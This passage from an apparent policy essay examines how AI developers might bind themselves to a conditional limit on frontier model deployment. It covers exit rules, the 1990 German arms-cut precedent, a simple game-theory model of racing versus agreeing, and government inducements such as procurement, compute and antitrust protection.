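The others can give notice too, but one that waits 30 days to see whether D changes its mind will stay bound 30 days longer than D. Each is safest giving notice on the same day as D, so one departure could end the whole agreement even if the other three would rather have kept it.

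The members could agree in advance that on the day D leaves, the others would be free as well, unless all three had voted to continue. Nobody would have to rush, and D would have 90 days to reconsider, knowing that it might gain no head start. However, D could now threaten to bring down the whole agreement to win concessions.

A sudden collapse could also leave everyone worse off than a gradual end. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement that detects violations but can't prevent them may collapse suddenly, because its members can switch plenty of computing power to forbidden work at once. The members could raise the limit in steps over 60 days instead of abandoning it, but those who followed the steps would fall behind D.

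An exit fee might persuade D to stay, but a fixed sum probably wouldn't work for long. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that if AI brings enormous growth, sums that look very large today may come to seem trivial. A developer might sign, wait until its model was worth far more than the fee, and then pay and leave. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, so that they grow with what the developer stands to gain. But a fee large enough to keep D in might also stop it from signing.

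### Does the German case support such a clause?

The argument from 1990 goes roughly like this:

1. Germany promised to limit its army before the treaty that would bind its neighbors had entered into force.
2. Making the cuts wait for that treaty made the promise easier to give.
3. Germany kept the promise.
4. AI developers are also reluctant to accept limits before their rivals do.
5. So developers could accept a limit that starts once their rivals are bound, and they would keep it.

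The first and third premises are documented, and the second is likely. The fourth fits the employees' statement in *Pacing the Frontier* that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. But the conclusion follows only if the conditions that made the German promise work also hold for AI developers. Germany had four advantages.

*Its own reasons to cut.* This advantage holds only in part. Germany was the only party making this promise, and it was going to shrink its army anyway. Under the clause, four developers make the same promise, and all four have to keep it. They have some reasons of their own to be careful, such as lawsuits and the fear of an accident. Investors may also mind short delays less than one would expect. When Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according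 to Parekh. But that is only one morning's trading, and a six-week delay is much easier to accept than a limit without a fixed end.

Germany agreed to cut its forces in return for unity and the withdrawal of Soviet troops, which it wanted however many soldiers its neighbors kept. The developers would receive only each other's restraint, which one that expects to win the race may not value much. The clause offers them no separate benefit, though governments could supply one.

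The CFE treaty was almost finished when Genscher made his promise. Negotiators had been at work for 17 months, and they signed it less than 12 weeks later. AI developers have no common test, limit or panel, and no draft close to signature. A government could speed up the drafting by proposing a text itself. Money would not help much, because the companies still have to agree on what counts as dangerous.

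Germany had three to four years to make its cuts and could not have rebuilt its army in a few weeks. A developer can release a finished model within hours, and its research is also speeding up. According to Scientific American, Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. No payment can make software change as slowly as an army, so the limit has to rely on quick inspections and short deadlines instead. This is why the panel has 14 days to decide, though even that may be too long.

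Since a limit on AI deployment would lack these advantages, the German case gives some support to the idea that a condition makes a limit easier to promise, but much less to the idea that developers would keep the promise.

### What governments could pay

A side payment is something of value that a party receives for joining an agreement, apart from the other members' restraint. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple way to estimate how large it would have to be. In their model of two rival states, an agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which has probability *p* if the two race. A state that would win with probability *q* if no catastrophe happened can expect this from racing:

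*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*

The state prefers the agreement if the result is below 1. Aarne and Petrie use an example in which winning is worth 1.5 (*W*) and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (*p*). A state with an even chance of winning gets 0.675 from racing, so it joins without payment. A leader with an 80% chance gets 1.08, so it stays out unless a payment raises the agreement's value to it by at least 8%. If winning is worth 2, the leader gets 1.44 from racing, and the payment has to be more than five times as large. If winning is worth 1.5 but the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the leader gets 0.96 and joins without payment.

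The required payment could well be higher for companies. In the model, losing is no better than a catastrophe, but a company that comes second can still make a lot of money, so it has less reason to fear racing.

Market access is probably the most practical inducement. A government could buy AI services only from developers that had accepted the limit, which would give D a reason to sign. The members would not be punishing a competitor themselves, because the government would set the terms. The policy would have little effect on E, which gives its model away. If D had the best model and still refused to sign, the government would have to do without it, and its army and intelligence agencies might resist that.

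Governments could also offer members computing power, such as time in public data centers. They could deliver it month by month and stop if the panel found a violation, whereas a single upfront payment would give a developer no reason to keep its promise afterward. But extra computing power could speed up the research that the agreement is meant to slow, so governments would have to reserve it for safety work or for serving certified models to customers, and check how developers used it. The offer would also appeal less to a company like Google that has large data centers of its own.

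The government could offer protection from liability, promising that a developer that followed the limit would not have to pay damages if its model caused harm. This would cost the government nothing up front. However, Amodei's outline for a law rules it out, and Mowshowitz agrees, calling liability a vital tool. The protection would also weaken a motive that the agreement needs, because fear of lawsuits is one of the few reasons developers already have to be careful.

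Protection from antitrust suits would avoid that drawback if it covered only signing and keeping the agreement. Developers would still have to pay for any harm their models caused, but customers could no longer sue them for holding a model back. Congress would have to define the protected agreement narrowly, or companies could use the protection to fix prices.
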